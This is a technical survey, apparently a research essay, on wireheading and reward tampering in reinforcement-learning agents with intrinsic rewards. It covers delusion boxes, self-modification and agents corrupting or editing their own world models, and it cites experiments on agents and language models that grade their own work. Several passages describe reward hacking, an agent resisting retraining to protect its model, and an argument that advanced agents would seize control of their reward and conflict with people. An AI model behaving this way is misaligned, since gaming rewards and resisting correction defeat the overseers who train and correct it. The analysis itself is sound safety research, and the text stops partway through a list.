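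When an agent and its reward function share the same observations, an agent that tampers with them may lose information it needs to find its way or carry out later steps. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that sharing observations weakens the incentive to tamper. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and keep its own view clear. A separate camera may be harder to reach, but an agent that can reach it has more to gain from tampering. Agents that compute an intrinsic reward from their own observations share those observations with the reward function. This doesn't protect an entropy seeker in front of a noisy box, because it doesn't need to see anything else.

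One remedy is a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history. If some fixed plan reliably completes the task, the designers can reward the agent only while its history matches that plan. In the grid, the agent would get its reward only if it stepped up, then right, and then stopped. Visiting the special squares would earn nothing, whatever the camera showed. In theory this always works when such a plan exists, but designers who already knew the plan could simply program the agent to follow it. They would want a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it, which again requires inferring what happened from observations the agent can influence. The remedy also fails if the agent replaces the reward function.

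The other remedy is Hibbard's, which Everitt and colleagues call belief-based reward because the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as its input. They add two conditions for it to work. The function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, which may be hard if they consist of the activations of a neural network. The beliefs also have to include whatever the task is about. A model that has learned only to predict observations will keep track of the real diamond only if some future observation could reveal it. This condition holds in the grid because the agent can clear its view. If the photographs could never come off, the real diamond would not affect any future observation, and the model could drop it without predicting any worse. Everitt and colleagues also ask whether the agent would protect or alter the predictive model itself, which depends on how it plans for later changes to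 that model.

### Reward as evidence about utility

Both of Hibbard's steps require the designers to specify what is valuable. Providing a reward signal is easier, and Everitt and Hutter try to keep that advantage in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent assumes that there is a true utility function it doesn't know, and treats each reward as evidence about that function rather than as something to maximise.

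This change isn't enough on its own. Take a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It considers two possible utility functions, both of which give the neutral position 0. The first, with probability 2/3, gives a loss −1, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives a loss +1. If the agent deliberately loses and fixes its reward sensor at +1, only the second function can explain the reward. The agent becomes certain that it was supposed to lose, and assigns the loss a utility of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. It has manipulated the evidence about its goal instead of achieving it. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further constraints, such an agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward seeker.

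Their solution is to compare two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show reward r in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given the agent's uncertainty about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree for every state that could result. With the sensor fixed at +1, B gives that reward a probability of 1, but after a loss C gives it only 1/3, so the agent may not take the action. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

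V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The sum is over states s and utility functions u and no longer includes the observed reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The principle behind this constraint is adapted from Armstrong. Deciding to look in the fridge should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Similarly, the agent's choice of action should not, on average, change its beliefs about what is valuable.

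In a small simulation with five states of the world and four settings of the reward sensor, an ordinary reward seeker always chose the setting that displayed the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent took only permitted actions, and under most parameter values all of these left the sensor accurate. The test can still permit tampering. In the chess example, the agent may fix the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, because the accurate reward there would also be 0, but it gains nothing by doing so.

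The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. A longer sequence might create new problems. For example, Hibbard warns that, in general, an agent that maximises utility under constraints will choose actions that remove them. The designers also need to give the agent beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

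### Does the remedy work for intrinsic rewards?

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave the incentives from intrinsic objectives to future work. Surprise, information gain and empowerment are already computed from a model, but that doesn't give them Hibbard's protection. They measure the model's predictions or the state of the agent's beliefs, whereas Hibbard's agent uses its model to estimate a particular feature of the world. Treating the reward as evidence doesn't help either, because the agent calculates an intrinsic reward itself, so the reward gives no information about what anyone else wants.

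An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* suggests testing a utility function by changing only the program in the delusion box and keeping the inner environment the same. If this never changes the utility of a state, the agent has no reason to use the box. If it can change the utility by at most a small amount ε, the agent can gain at most ε by using the box. A utility function can fail this test even if its input is the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function whose value is the reward after the sensor has distorted it. The distortion is part of the state of the world, so the agent can obtain maximum utility by fixing the sensor at its highest reading.

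Surprise at the next observation clearly fails, since a noisy box goes on surprising even an agent that has a perfect model of it.

We could try to fix the surprise reward as Hibbard does, by rewarding the agent for surprise at a hidden variable instead of an observation. In his first world, this would mean rewarding it for the expected value of −log₂ P(r | h). An agent that keeps looking is certain of r and gets 0 bits. After one missed look it gets 0.08 bits, and if it leaves the box on for long enough it gets close to 1 bit. This utility function has the form Hibbard requires, an average over hidden states, but it rewards the agent for blinding itself. Hibbard's agents therefore avoid the box because their goals reward *accurate* beliefs about something behind it, not because they compute utility from a model.

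The prediction-seeking agent is easier to fix. Ring and Orseau's version uses the delusion box because the box lets it make its own observations predictable. Hibbard's first agent also gets its utility from correct predictions, but it has to predict a variable in the environment, beyond the box, and it cannot use the box to simplify that variable.

An agent rewarded for information gain about the inner environment already has much of this protection, but only while it has something to learn. In Hibbard's first world, an agent that wants to know which program describes its environment becomes indifferent to the box once it knows the rules and the 1% error rate. Hibbard's agent has to keep looking because it needs to know the current value of r, not just the rules by which r changes.

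For empowerment over states of the inner environment, the answer depends on whether the averaging over hidden states comes before or after the channel capacity is computed. In the example of the robot facing a door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, Hibbard's formula would compute the empowerment in each hidden state, 0 bits if the door is locked and 1 bit if it isn't, and then average them to get 0.5 bits. The result is the same whether or not the robot can see the door, so covering the camera doesn't reduce the robot's utility unless it needs its sight to get somewhere better. The alternative is to average the effects of each action first and then compute the channel capacity from what the robot knows. As derived earlier, this gives 0.5 bits with a clear view of the door and 0.32 without one. Only the second method directly rewards the robot for keeping its view clear, though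 neither rewards it for a forged picture.

These are the results for an agent whose model is accurate:

| Rewarded quantity | Can the box increase it? | Does blinding the agent reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the next observation | Yes, with noise | Only if the fake observations are predictable |
| Surprise at a hidden variable | Yes, by hiding the variable | No, it increases it |
| Information gain about the inner environment | No | Yes, while there is something to learn |
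| Empowerment over observations | Yes | No |
| Empowerment over inner states, averaged over hidden states | No | Only if the agent needs to see to reach better states |
| Empowerment over inner states, given what the agent knows | No | Yes, if the effects of its actions depend on what it can't see |
| Correct guesses about a named hidden variable | No | Yes, while the variable changes unpredictably |

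The last row offers strong protection, but it requires the designers to name a variable, and they often use intrinsic rewards because nobody has specified what matters. Information gain and empowerment over inner states only require the designers to specify what counts as the inner environment and what belongs to the box. The agent still has to match that distinction to something in its learned model, and a mistake could bring the box's settings back into the reward.

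Every row also depends on the accuracy of the model. Hibbard's agent computes its utility from the probabilities its own model assigns to the hidden states. If a faulty model made the agent certain of r at every step, it would compute a utility of 1 even if half of its guesses were wrong.

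## Incentives to corrupt the model

An agent may be able to make its own model less accurate. The robot that computes its empowerment from a table of buttons and pictures could choose experiences that mislead it, for example by trying each combination of buttons until it works once and then never trying it again. It could also edit the table, or the rule that updates the table after each trial. If it is rewarded for learning, it could forget something it knows and learn it again.

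Even an agent with no access to its own files may be able to forget, because a neural network often loses older knowledge when it trains on new data.

### Which model judges the future?

Suppose the robot considers overwriting its table to raise its computed empowerment from 2 bits to 5. If it scores this plan with its current table, it expects to still have 2 bits afterwards, so it expects no gain. But if it scores the plan with the overwritten table, it expects 5 bits. An agent's incentive to corrupt its model therefore depends on whether it judges a future by its present model or by its later one.

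The same question arises when an agent can rewrite its utility function. In 2016, Everitt and his co-authors compared three kinds of self-modifying agents. One kind scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to switch to a function that always returns 1. If it discounts utility by a factor of 0.9 per step, this plan is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no plan can be worth more. In their example, a chess player finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command that sets its utility to 1. It then has no reason to play good moves.

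Another kind of agent uses its present utility function but ignores that a rewritten version of itself would choose differently. It is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may damage itself by accident. An agent avoids both problems if it uses its present function and also foresees what its successor would do. The proof of this covers every optimal policy of such an agent, while Hibbard's Proposition 4 shows only that a policy without self-modification is among the optimal ones.

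These proofs assume that self-modification doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the environment, so they don't cover the robot's table. They also don't guarantee that the agent will keep learning. Everitt and his co-authors note that exploring usually lowers expected utility, so even the careful agent might modify itself to stop exploring and then be stuck with a wrong model.

### Protecting the model or ignoring its changes

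In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues ask the same question about the model. Their belief-based reward function takes the agent's belief state as input, and this state is a set of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. One model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9).

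Suppose state 1 means that a parcel has arrived, and the reward function returns the first number. When the agent is fairly sure that the parcel has arrived, it receives 0.9 with the first model but only 0.1 with the second, so with the second model it would do better to keep the parcel away. Nothing in the world has changed, and both models may predict equally well. Further training could cause this switch as easily as tampering could.

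How the agent responds depends on how it plans. According to Claim 8, an agent that foresees its later self acting on a changed model may have an incentive to preserve its current model. In the parcel example, it would expect its retrained self to keep parcels away, so it would resist the retraining even if the new model were more accurate. It could also allow the retraining and change the reward function to match, so that it reads the second number instead of the first.

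Claim 9 concerns an agent that ignores changes to its model. It plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions, and it scores the results with that model's belief states. Changing the model does not affect the rewards the agent calculates, so the agent has no incentive to influence the model. Everitt and colleagues add that the designers must also stop the agent from treating its future models as evidence about the world.

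Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If engineers inspected the robot's model and gave the robot more freedom whenever the model looked accurate, the model would no longer be private, and the robot might have a reason to change it to make it look accurate.

The claims also differ in strength. Everitt and colleagues derive them from diagrams of which variables can influence which others. From such a diagram they can prove that an incentive is absent, as in Claim 9, but not that one is present, so in Claim 8 they say only that the agent "may" have one. An agent with no incentive to influence its model also has no incentive to protect it from accidents.

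The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent the designers get. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that agents trained with some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions an agent will actually take next, plan for changes to the reward function. Agents trained with Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will always take the action that now looks best, may ignore those changes.

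### When changing the model is the goal

An agent rewarded for gaining knowledge can't ignore changes to its model, because those changes earn the reward. If it used its present model to calculate every future reward, assuming that model would stay the same, it would expect to learn nothing.

Hibbard points out that an agent can't look ahead with its existing prediction model to find out whether a different one would be more accurate, because the existing model treats its own probabilities as correct. The agent has to compare the models with its history instead.

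The ideal information seeker avoids this problem because it has a fixed rule for updating its beliefs. In the signal-light example, it can calculate that a look will gain an expected 0.53 bits, but it can't predict which hypothesis the look will favor. So it might seem enough to apply Claim 9 to the updating rule and let the beliefs change freely.

Judging the future by the present model removes the incentive to fake empowerment, but leaves the incentive to fake knowledge if the agent can also write to its beliefs. Entropy is a property of those beliefs, whether or not they are true. If the agent makes itself certain of something, its beliefs will have low entropy, and its present model can predict this correctly. In the case of the false table, by contrast, the robot's present model predicts that the extra control won't exist.

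### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose a lock has eight possible codes, all equally likely. An agent that learns the correct code reduces its uncertainty from 3 bits to 0, gaining 3 bits of information. If it can erase the code from its memory, it can learn it again. If the reward counts learning but doesn't penalize forgetting, an agent that learns the code ten times earns 30 bits, although it knows no more than it did after the first time.

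The remedy is to charge the agent for forgetting. It then loses 3 bits with each of its nine erasures and earns 30 − 27 = 3 bits overall. The same holds for any sequence of learning and forgetting, because the intermediate terms cancel:

sum of [H(before) − H(after)] = H(at the start) − H(at the end)

If the agent discounts later rewards, erasing is a clear loss, since the charge comes now and the repayment comes later.

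The penalty for erasure works only if the reward calculation registers the erasure. An agent that measures its entropy just before and just after each observation would miss an erasure that happens between observations. Some measures of information gain can't register a loss at all. Mantiuk and colleagues reward one of their agents with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its estimate of the situation after an observation and its forecast before it. This divergence is never negative, so an agent with this reward could get worse at forecasting without losing any reward.

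A reward for learning progress, such as Hou and colleagues' decrease in prediction error, has a similar gap. It compares errors only in the agent's current situation. If an agent's network forgot one room while training in another, the agent would not be penalized for forgetting, and it would earn a reward for relearning the first room when it went back.

Whether the cycle is worthwhile also depends on what else the agent can learn. If erasing the code takes one step and relearning it takes five, the agent earns 3 bits every six steps, or 0.5 bits a step. An agent that can learn new facts faster than this has no reason to forget old ones.

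### Forced certainty

An agent rewarded for reducing the entropy of its beliefs can get that reward without learning anything if it can edit those beliefs. Suppose it gives even odds that a door is locked, then changes its stored probability to 99% without looking at the door. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, so it receives a reward of 0.92 bits. Any system that trains on its own confidence, including a language model, has the same weakness.

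Charging for forgetting doesn't help here, because by this measure the agent hasn't forgotten anything. The reward has to depend on whether the beliefs are accurate. One way to do this is to wait until the answer is known and score the agent on the probability it gave to that answer:

log score = log₂ q(x)

Here x is the true answer and q(x) is the probability the agent assigned to it. At even odds, the agent scores −1 whether the door turns out to be locked or not. If it edits its belief that the door is locked to 99%, it scores −0.01 if the door is locked and −6.64 if it isn't. Under its earlier beliefs, these outcomes are equally likely, so its expected score falls from −1 to −3.33. If the agent averaged over its new beliefs instead, it would expect −0.08 and judge the edit a large improvement. The score therefore removes the incentive only if the agent judges the edit by the beliefs it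 has before making it.

The log score is an example of a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule S is proper if an agent whose beliefs are p can't expect a better score from any other probabilities q:

Σ p(x) · S(p, x) ≥ Σ p(x) · S(q, x)

For the log score, the difference between the two sides is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, which is 2.33 bits in the example. The quadratic score, −(1 − q(x))² for a yes-or-no question, is also proper, and the same edit lowers its expected value from −0.25 to −0.49. The score q(x) looks reasonable but is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. An agent that is 60% sure that the door is locked expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it keeps this belief, and 0.6 if it makes itself certain.

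A reward for improving the log score still encourages honest learning. Suppose the agent can look at the door through a sensor that is right nine times in ten:

| What the agent does | Expected fall in entropy | Expected change in log score |
|---|---|---|
| Looks through the sensor | 0.53 bits | +0.53 |
| Sets its belief to 99% | 0.92 bits | −2.33 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 |

The two measures agree about the look because an agent's expected log score after an honest update is the negative of its remaining entropy. They differ only when a belief changes without evidence.

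A scoring rule needs a true answer to compare with the forecast. If the agent can use a delusion box to make the door appear locked, it can force its belief to 99% and then forge the answer to match. Some questions, such as which of several hypotheses describes the whole world, may never be settled by a single observation, so designers can score only the predictions that follow from each hypothesis.

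A proper scoring rule does not make an agent choose difficult questions. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker could report honest probabilities and still do best by making all its observations zeros. Rewarding the agent for improving its answers to a fixed set of questions about the inner environment would avoid this, but the designers would have to choose the questions.

### Control that exists only in the model

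Suppose a lever is meant to switch a light on or off but fails 40% of the time. The agent's choice has little effect on the light, so the lever gives the agent only 0.03 bits of empowerment. If the agent's model wrongly gives the lever no chance of failing, the same formula returns 1 bit. The agent would then prefer this lever to one it knows fails 10% of the time, which is worth 0.53 bits.

An agent that judges the future by its present model has no reason to introduce this error on purpose. But if the error is already there, the agent may have a reason to keep it. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the lever is perfect and a 30% chance that it fails 40% of the time. After enough tests to find out, it would have 1 bit or 0.03 bits, an average of 0.71. Whether this looks like an improvement depends on how it scores the lever before the tests:

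- If it averages over both hypotheses, it expects the lever to work 88% of the time and computes 0.47 bits. Testing raises its expected score by 0.24.
- If it uses only the more probable hypothesis, it computes 1 bit. Testing lowers its expected score by 0.29.

The second agent does better to leave the lever untested, but only if it scores the lever with one hypothesis while planning with both. If it also planned with only the favorable hypothesis, it would expect the tests to succeed and would be indifferent to running them. An agent that averages over the hypotheses avoids the problem, because learning more about a lever can never lower the agent's expected capacity.

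#### A bound that depends on real transitions

The decoder in variational empowerment infers which action caused a result. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is often easier than predicting what an action will do. In a grid, only one action could have moved the agent from one cell to a particular neighbor, but the agent's next cell could be any of four.

Let p(a | s, s′) be the true probability that action a was responsible for a change from state s to state s′, and let q(a | s, s′) be the decoder's estimate. For a given way of choosing actions,

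I(A; S′) = H(A) + average of log₂ p(a | s, s′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the result. The right-hand side is the variational score, a lower bound that *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) credits to Barber and Agakov. Even with a bad decoder, its expected value can't exceed the true information. The decoder forecasts which action the agent took, and because the log score is proper, no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities. The expected score also can't exceed the agent's empowerment, even if the agent chooses its actions poorly, because empowerment is the maximum of the true information over all ways of choosing them.

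This protection depends on where the transitions come from. In the derivation in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the average is over p(s′ | a, s), the probabilities with which states really follow actions. Many agents save time by practising inside their world model, which supplies imagined transitions instead. If the agent moves the faulty lever up or down with equal probability, its estimated empowerment in bits is:

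| Decoder's confidence that the light matches the lever | Real transitions | Imagined transitions, with a perfect lever |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 99% (too confident) | −1.67 | 0.99 |

On real transitions, the overconfident decoder gets a large penalty each of the four times in ten that the light doesn't follow the lever. In imagined transitions the light always follows the lever, so the decoder scores almost the full bit. The bound is still valid, but it applies to the information in the imagined world, where the lever does carry 1 bit. A correct decoder trained on real transitions reduces the false score but doesn't eliminate it.

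Even with real transitions, the guarantee covers only the expected value. A lever that fails 40% of the time works three times in a row with a probability of 0.22. If an agent tries 100 such levers three times each, about 22 will look perfectly reliable, and an agent that chooses the lever with the highest estimate will pick one of those.

The states in the formula can also be part of the model. When the true state isn't available, *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) starts from an estimated one. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) measures the information between actions and later states in a learned representation, which depends at each moment on the previous action as well as the new observation. In principle, the model could raise its score by copying the action into the representation, which would let the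 decoder identify every action perfectly, whatever happened in the world.

An error about empowerment may also last longer than other errors. A robot rewarded for having the light on will use the lever and soon see it fail, but one rewarded only for being able to switch the light can stay beside the lever and never touch it. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the action sequences in the calculation are used only for internal planning. The robot may therefore never collect the observations that would correct its model.

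### Planners that find the errors

An agent can benefit from a mistake in its model without editing the model, by searching through enough plans. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search inside a released world model for actions that lead to a goal image. In each round, a standard planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, and samples the next round from a distribution fitted to those 30.

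On a task that requires getting through a door in a wall, the plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. Of the 122 problems solved in at least one round, the final plan failed on 64. The longer the planner searches, the more sequences it can find that look good because the model is wrong about them.

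Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Keeping actions within the range of the training data helped on the wall task but did not change the failure rate on a robot-arm task. On these two tasks, the model's predicted distance barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect.

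Their fix is close to the decoder described above. A small network trained on real data infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. Because the models predict only one state for every five actions, the network infers the sum of the five. With this check, success on the wall task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. Some of the remaining errors occur because some position labels in the training data for this task don't match the pictures. A model that Tian and colleagues retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

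These planners were given external goals, so carrying out a plan showed whether it worked. An empowerment seeker searches for states where its model predicts many different outcomes, and the same kind of selection should favor states where the model overestimates how many there are. The agent would have less opportunity to notice the error, because it doesn't need to carry out its plans.

#### How far a wrong model can be trusted

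*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies, or ways of acting, in the opposite order from the real world. It proves that every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, apart from trivial cases and models whose errors never affect the ranking. This is true even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but the difference between the two policies may be tiny and the agent may never find the pair.

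The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a large misranking becomes possible. Let δ be the model's largest error, measured as the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. Let ε be the loss we are willing to tolerate, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The safe horizon is

H = ½ × [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives 11 steps. Planning 101 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires the model's largest error to be 100 times smaller.

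The theorem assumes a reward that doesn't depend on the model. An intrinsic reward does, so an error in the model can make the agent wrong about both where its actions lead and what each place is worth. The agent that prefers the lever with the 40% failure rate makes its mistake at the first step, where an agent with a fixed reward would still be safe.

A cautious agent could plan for the possibility that its most probable model is wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that collects its most probable world models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, then picks the policy with the best result in the worst of those models. Their agent receives ordinary rewards, but we can apply the idea to the lever that is perfect with probability 0.7. With a threshold of 50%, the agent considers only the model in which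 the lever is perfect, and scores the lever at 1 bit. With a threshold of 95%, it also considers the model in which the lever is faulty, and the score drops to 0.03 bits.

Such an agent has little reason to test the lever, because in the worst case the test only confirms that the lever is bad. Cohen and Hutter address this by letting the agent hand some decisions to a mentor. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Their guarantee requires the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, and exact calculation would be intractable. Pessimism protects against mistakes but not tampering. If the agent could raise its belief that the lever is perfect to 99%, the hypothesis that it is faulty would drop out of the calculation.

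### Intrinsic rewards computed from learned models

Mantiuk and colleagues gave some agents predefined states. These agents built their model by counting how often each action led to each result. To make the model settle quickly, the researchers gave each observed result 100 times the combined weight of the initial guesses, so a single trial made the model about 99% confident that the same thing would happen again. Other agents learned their own representation with Dreamer, a system that compresses pictures and predicts what will come next.

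The Dreamer agents trained on intrinsic rewards alone in four kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They were then tested in new layouts with an ordinary task reward. Novelty and information gain gave better results in predictable grids, and empowerment in random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least as well as either alone.

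These agents stayed interested in noise, although in theory an agent rewarded for information gain should lose interest in it. The counting agent kept returning to slippery ice to try to predict it and often slid into lava. The Dreamer agent watched walls that moved at random. Its reward helps to explain this, because the reward measures how much each picture changes the agent's estimate of the present situation, and a random wall changes that estimate every time. A measure of what the agent had learned about the rules of the grid would have fallen towards zero.

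The empowerment seekers settled in open areas far from walls when the grid was predictable. In random grids, they kept moving to maintain their influence. Their Dreamer version assumed random actions because searching for the best ones required too much computation. This would tend to make its estimate of the agents' control too low. But the estimate also came from the learned model, and Mantiuk and colleagues don't report how it compared with the agents' true control, so it could have been too high or too low overall.

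The novelty seeker came closest to benefiting from a fault in its own model. It counted how often it had seen each learned representation, but a few dimensions of the representation kept changing as the model trained. Familiar places kept looking new as a result, and the agent saw and did less than any other agent. Mantiuk and colleagues describe these changes as a natural development of the world model, so the agent didn't cause them on purpose. But every change earned it a reward, so it had no reason to look for novelty elsewhere.

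## Do trained systems take the shortcut?

Mantiuk and colleagues' novelty seeker earned reward from the drift in its own representation without planning to. Most of the agents analysed so far instead calculate the value of every plan and choose the best one, so they take a shortcut whenever it has the highest value. A trained system may never find that shortcut, or it may get stuck on one that an ideal planner would hardly use.

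Many current systems learn by a policy-gradient method. A policy gives each possible action a probability π, and after each attempt the training program adjusts the policy's parameters:

change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(action)

The baseline is a typical reward for the situation. Training makes an action more probable if it earns more than the baseline and less probable if it earns less. The formula has no term for an action the system never tries. Suppose a robot has seven buttons and can rewire its camera only by entering a code of ten presses. If it presses buttons at random, each attempt has about a 1 in 282 million chance of success, so the robot will almost certainly finish training without a single rewiring to learn from. If one button rewired the camera, the robot would press it about once every seven steps.

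### Does training produce a wish for reward?

In the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training of this kind need not produce a system that wants reward. In the formula, the reward only sets the size and direction of an update, and the policy doesn't have to represent it. If a delivery robot receives a reward for each parcel it delivers, training strengthens whatever computations led to the delivery. Those computations may concern parcels and doorsteps rather than the reward.

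Turner also considers a system that understands its own training. Suppose the robot discovers that it could press its own reward button. If it already cares about delivering parcels, it can foresee that the reward would train it to press the button again and deliver fewer parcels, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

The argument covers only policy-gradient methods in which the system doesn't plan with a model of its reward. The reasoning about the button also assumes that the robot comes to care about parcels before it tries the button. A robot that had often pressed the button by chance would already have the habit of pressing it. Turner claims only that we shouldn't assume a trained system will value reward, not that it never could.

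Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their agent learns from experience what causes its reward and plans to get more of it. In their main example, a box displays a number for how well things are going in the world, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with the reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward is then 1, it depends on what the camera sees, and the agent's best plan is to control that and prevent anyone from interfering.

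This argument assumes that the agent thinks of hypotheses at least as well as a person does and acts sensibly given the value of testing them. It also assumes that the agent gives up little by running the test and has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended. Cohen and his co-authors go on to predict a conflict with people over resources. For that prediction, they also assume that the agent has enough possible actions to intervene successfully and could outwit weaker opponents.

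The two arguments differ mainly in their assumptions about what kind of system training produces. Turner's argument doesn't apply to a capable system that plans using predictions of its reward. But a system that has only learned habits and goals that happened to earn reward has no particular reason to run the experiment with the paper.

With intrinsic rewards, the designers may decide whether an agent pursues the rewarded quantity itself. The block-world agent that built stairs did so directly, because it chose its actions by their estimated empowerment. It also didn't need Cohen and his co-authors' experiment, because an agent that calculates its own reward already represents that reward as depending on its sensor readings or its model. A policy trained with a reward for prediction error is different, because it may learn to turn towards flickering objects without ever representing surprise.

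### A button that satisfies every need

An agent doesn't have to want reward for a shortcut to ruin its training. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with an internal reward modelled on hunger. The agent has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1. Every need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at each step. The agent relieves one by seeing a view that is new in that episode, another by picking up an object, and the third by operating a door. Its overall drive is

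D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent receives the decrease in D as its reward.

Metoyer used two small grid worlds, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. In both, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal in DoorKey or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor. Success also gives a task reward, which is nearly 1 if the agent is quick. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. They had seven actions, including "done", which normally does nothing. In the tampering condition, "done" set all three needs to zero.

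The first press gives the agent an internal reward of 0.75. If the needs grow by 1/160 a step, a second press ten steps later gives about 0.012, but the agent has lost exactly that much while the needs grew back. This loss cancels the gain, as it did for the agent that kept forgetting and relearning the code of a lock. So the total internal reward in an episode can never exceed 0.75, however often the agent presses the button.

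An ideal planner would therefore still do the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by solving the task and pressing the button once or twice, while no agent that failed the task could earn more than 0.75. The trained agents did very differently. This table gives the number of training runs, out of 20, in which the agent learned to solve the task. "Normalised" runs used a common technique that rescales the updates within each batch:

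| World and training | Solved with the button | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow needs, normalised | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey, slow needs, not normalised | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, normalised | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, not normalised | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow needs, normalised | 0 | 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents with the button succeeded in 2 of 80 runs, and agents without it succeeded in 71 of 80.

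In DoorKey, the failed agents acted almost at random rather than pressing the button obsessively. The entropy of their choices was between 2.66 and 2.79 bits, close to the 2.81 bits of seven equally likely actions. With slow needs they pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% of a fully random agent. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. They still collected 93% to 96% of the internal reward available.

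Metoyer suggests that an agent acting at random already presses often enough to keep its needs low, and that the frequent small rewards for relief then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but the records fit it. In 77 of the DoorKey runs, the agent reached the goal at least once but failed in the end, and it had partly learned to get there in only 7 of these.

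Two further comparisons show that the button caused the problem. In DoorKey with normalised updates, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the slow needs raised this to 20, and adding the button as well cut it to 1. Penalising each press restored success, with agents solving the task in 3 of 20 runs at a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 at 0.1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at the higher penalty. In a simplified version of the grid, an ideal planner stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. The learners needed a penalty somewhere between 0.01, just below that threshold, and 0.1, about nine times the threshold.

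Some agents without the button instead learned to repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, which relieved the same need. In DoorKey, 18 of 20 agents did this when their needs grew by 1/30 a step, although it was a poor strategy even by the internal reward, because the other two needs stayed high. In KeyCorridor, nearly every agent stopped doing this during training. Metoyer had expected the behavior to persist there too, which was one of 9 hypotheses out of 23 that the experiments did not support.

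This reward models satiation, not curiosity or empowerment. One of the needs responds to new views, but the agent gets the same relief from the button as from looking around. The experiment is therefore evidence about internally computed rewards in general. A closer test of curiosity would give a novelty seeker a button that erases its memory of what it has seen, but Metoyer did not try this. The results also come from two small worlds and essentially one configuration of one learning method, PPO. A different value for its setting that encourages random behavior might have helped agents that were stuck acting at random.

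### Models that grade their own work

The button was easy to find, and a language model that writes its own grade can inflate it even more easily. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) first prove a simple result about such cases. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, one action always earns 1, and honest work earns at most 0.6 a step. An optimal agent then gains at least 0.4 over honest work by choosing the action that earns 1 now, and it loses nothing later because that action is always available.

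They then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the model's reward was an external score for its answer.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward.
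- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

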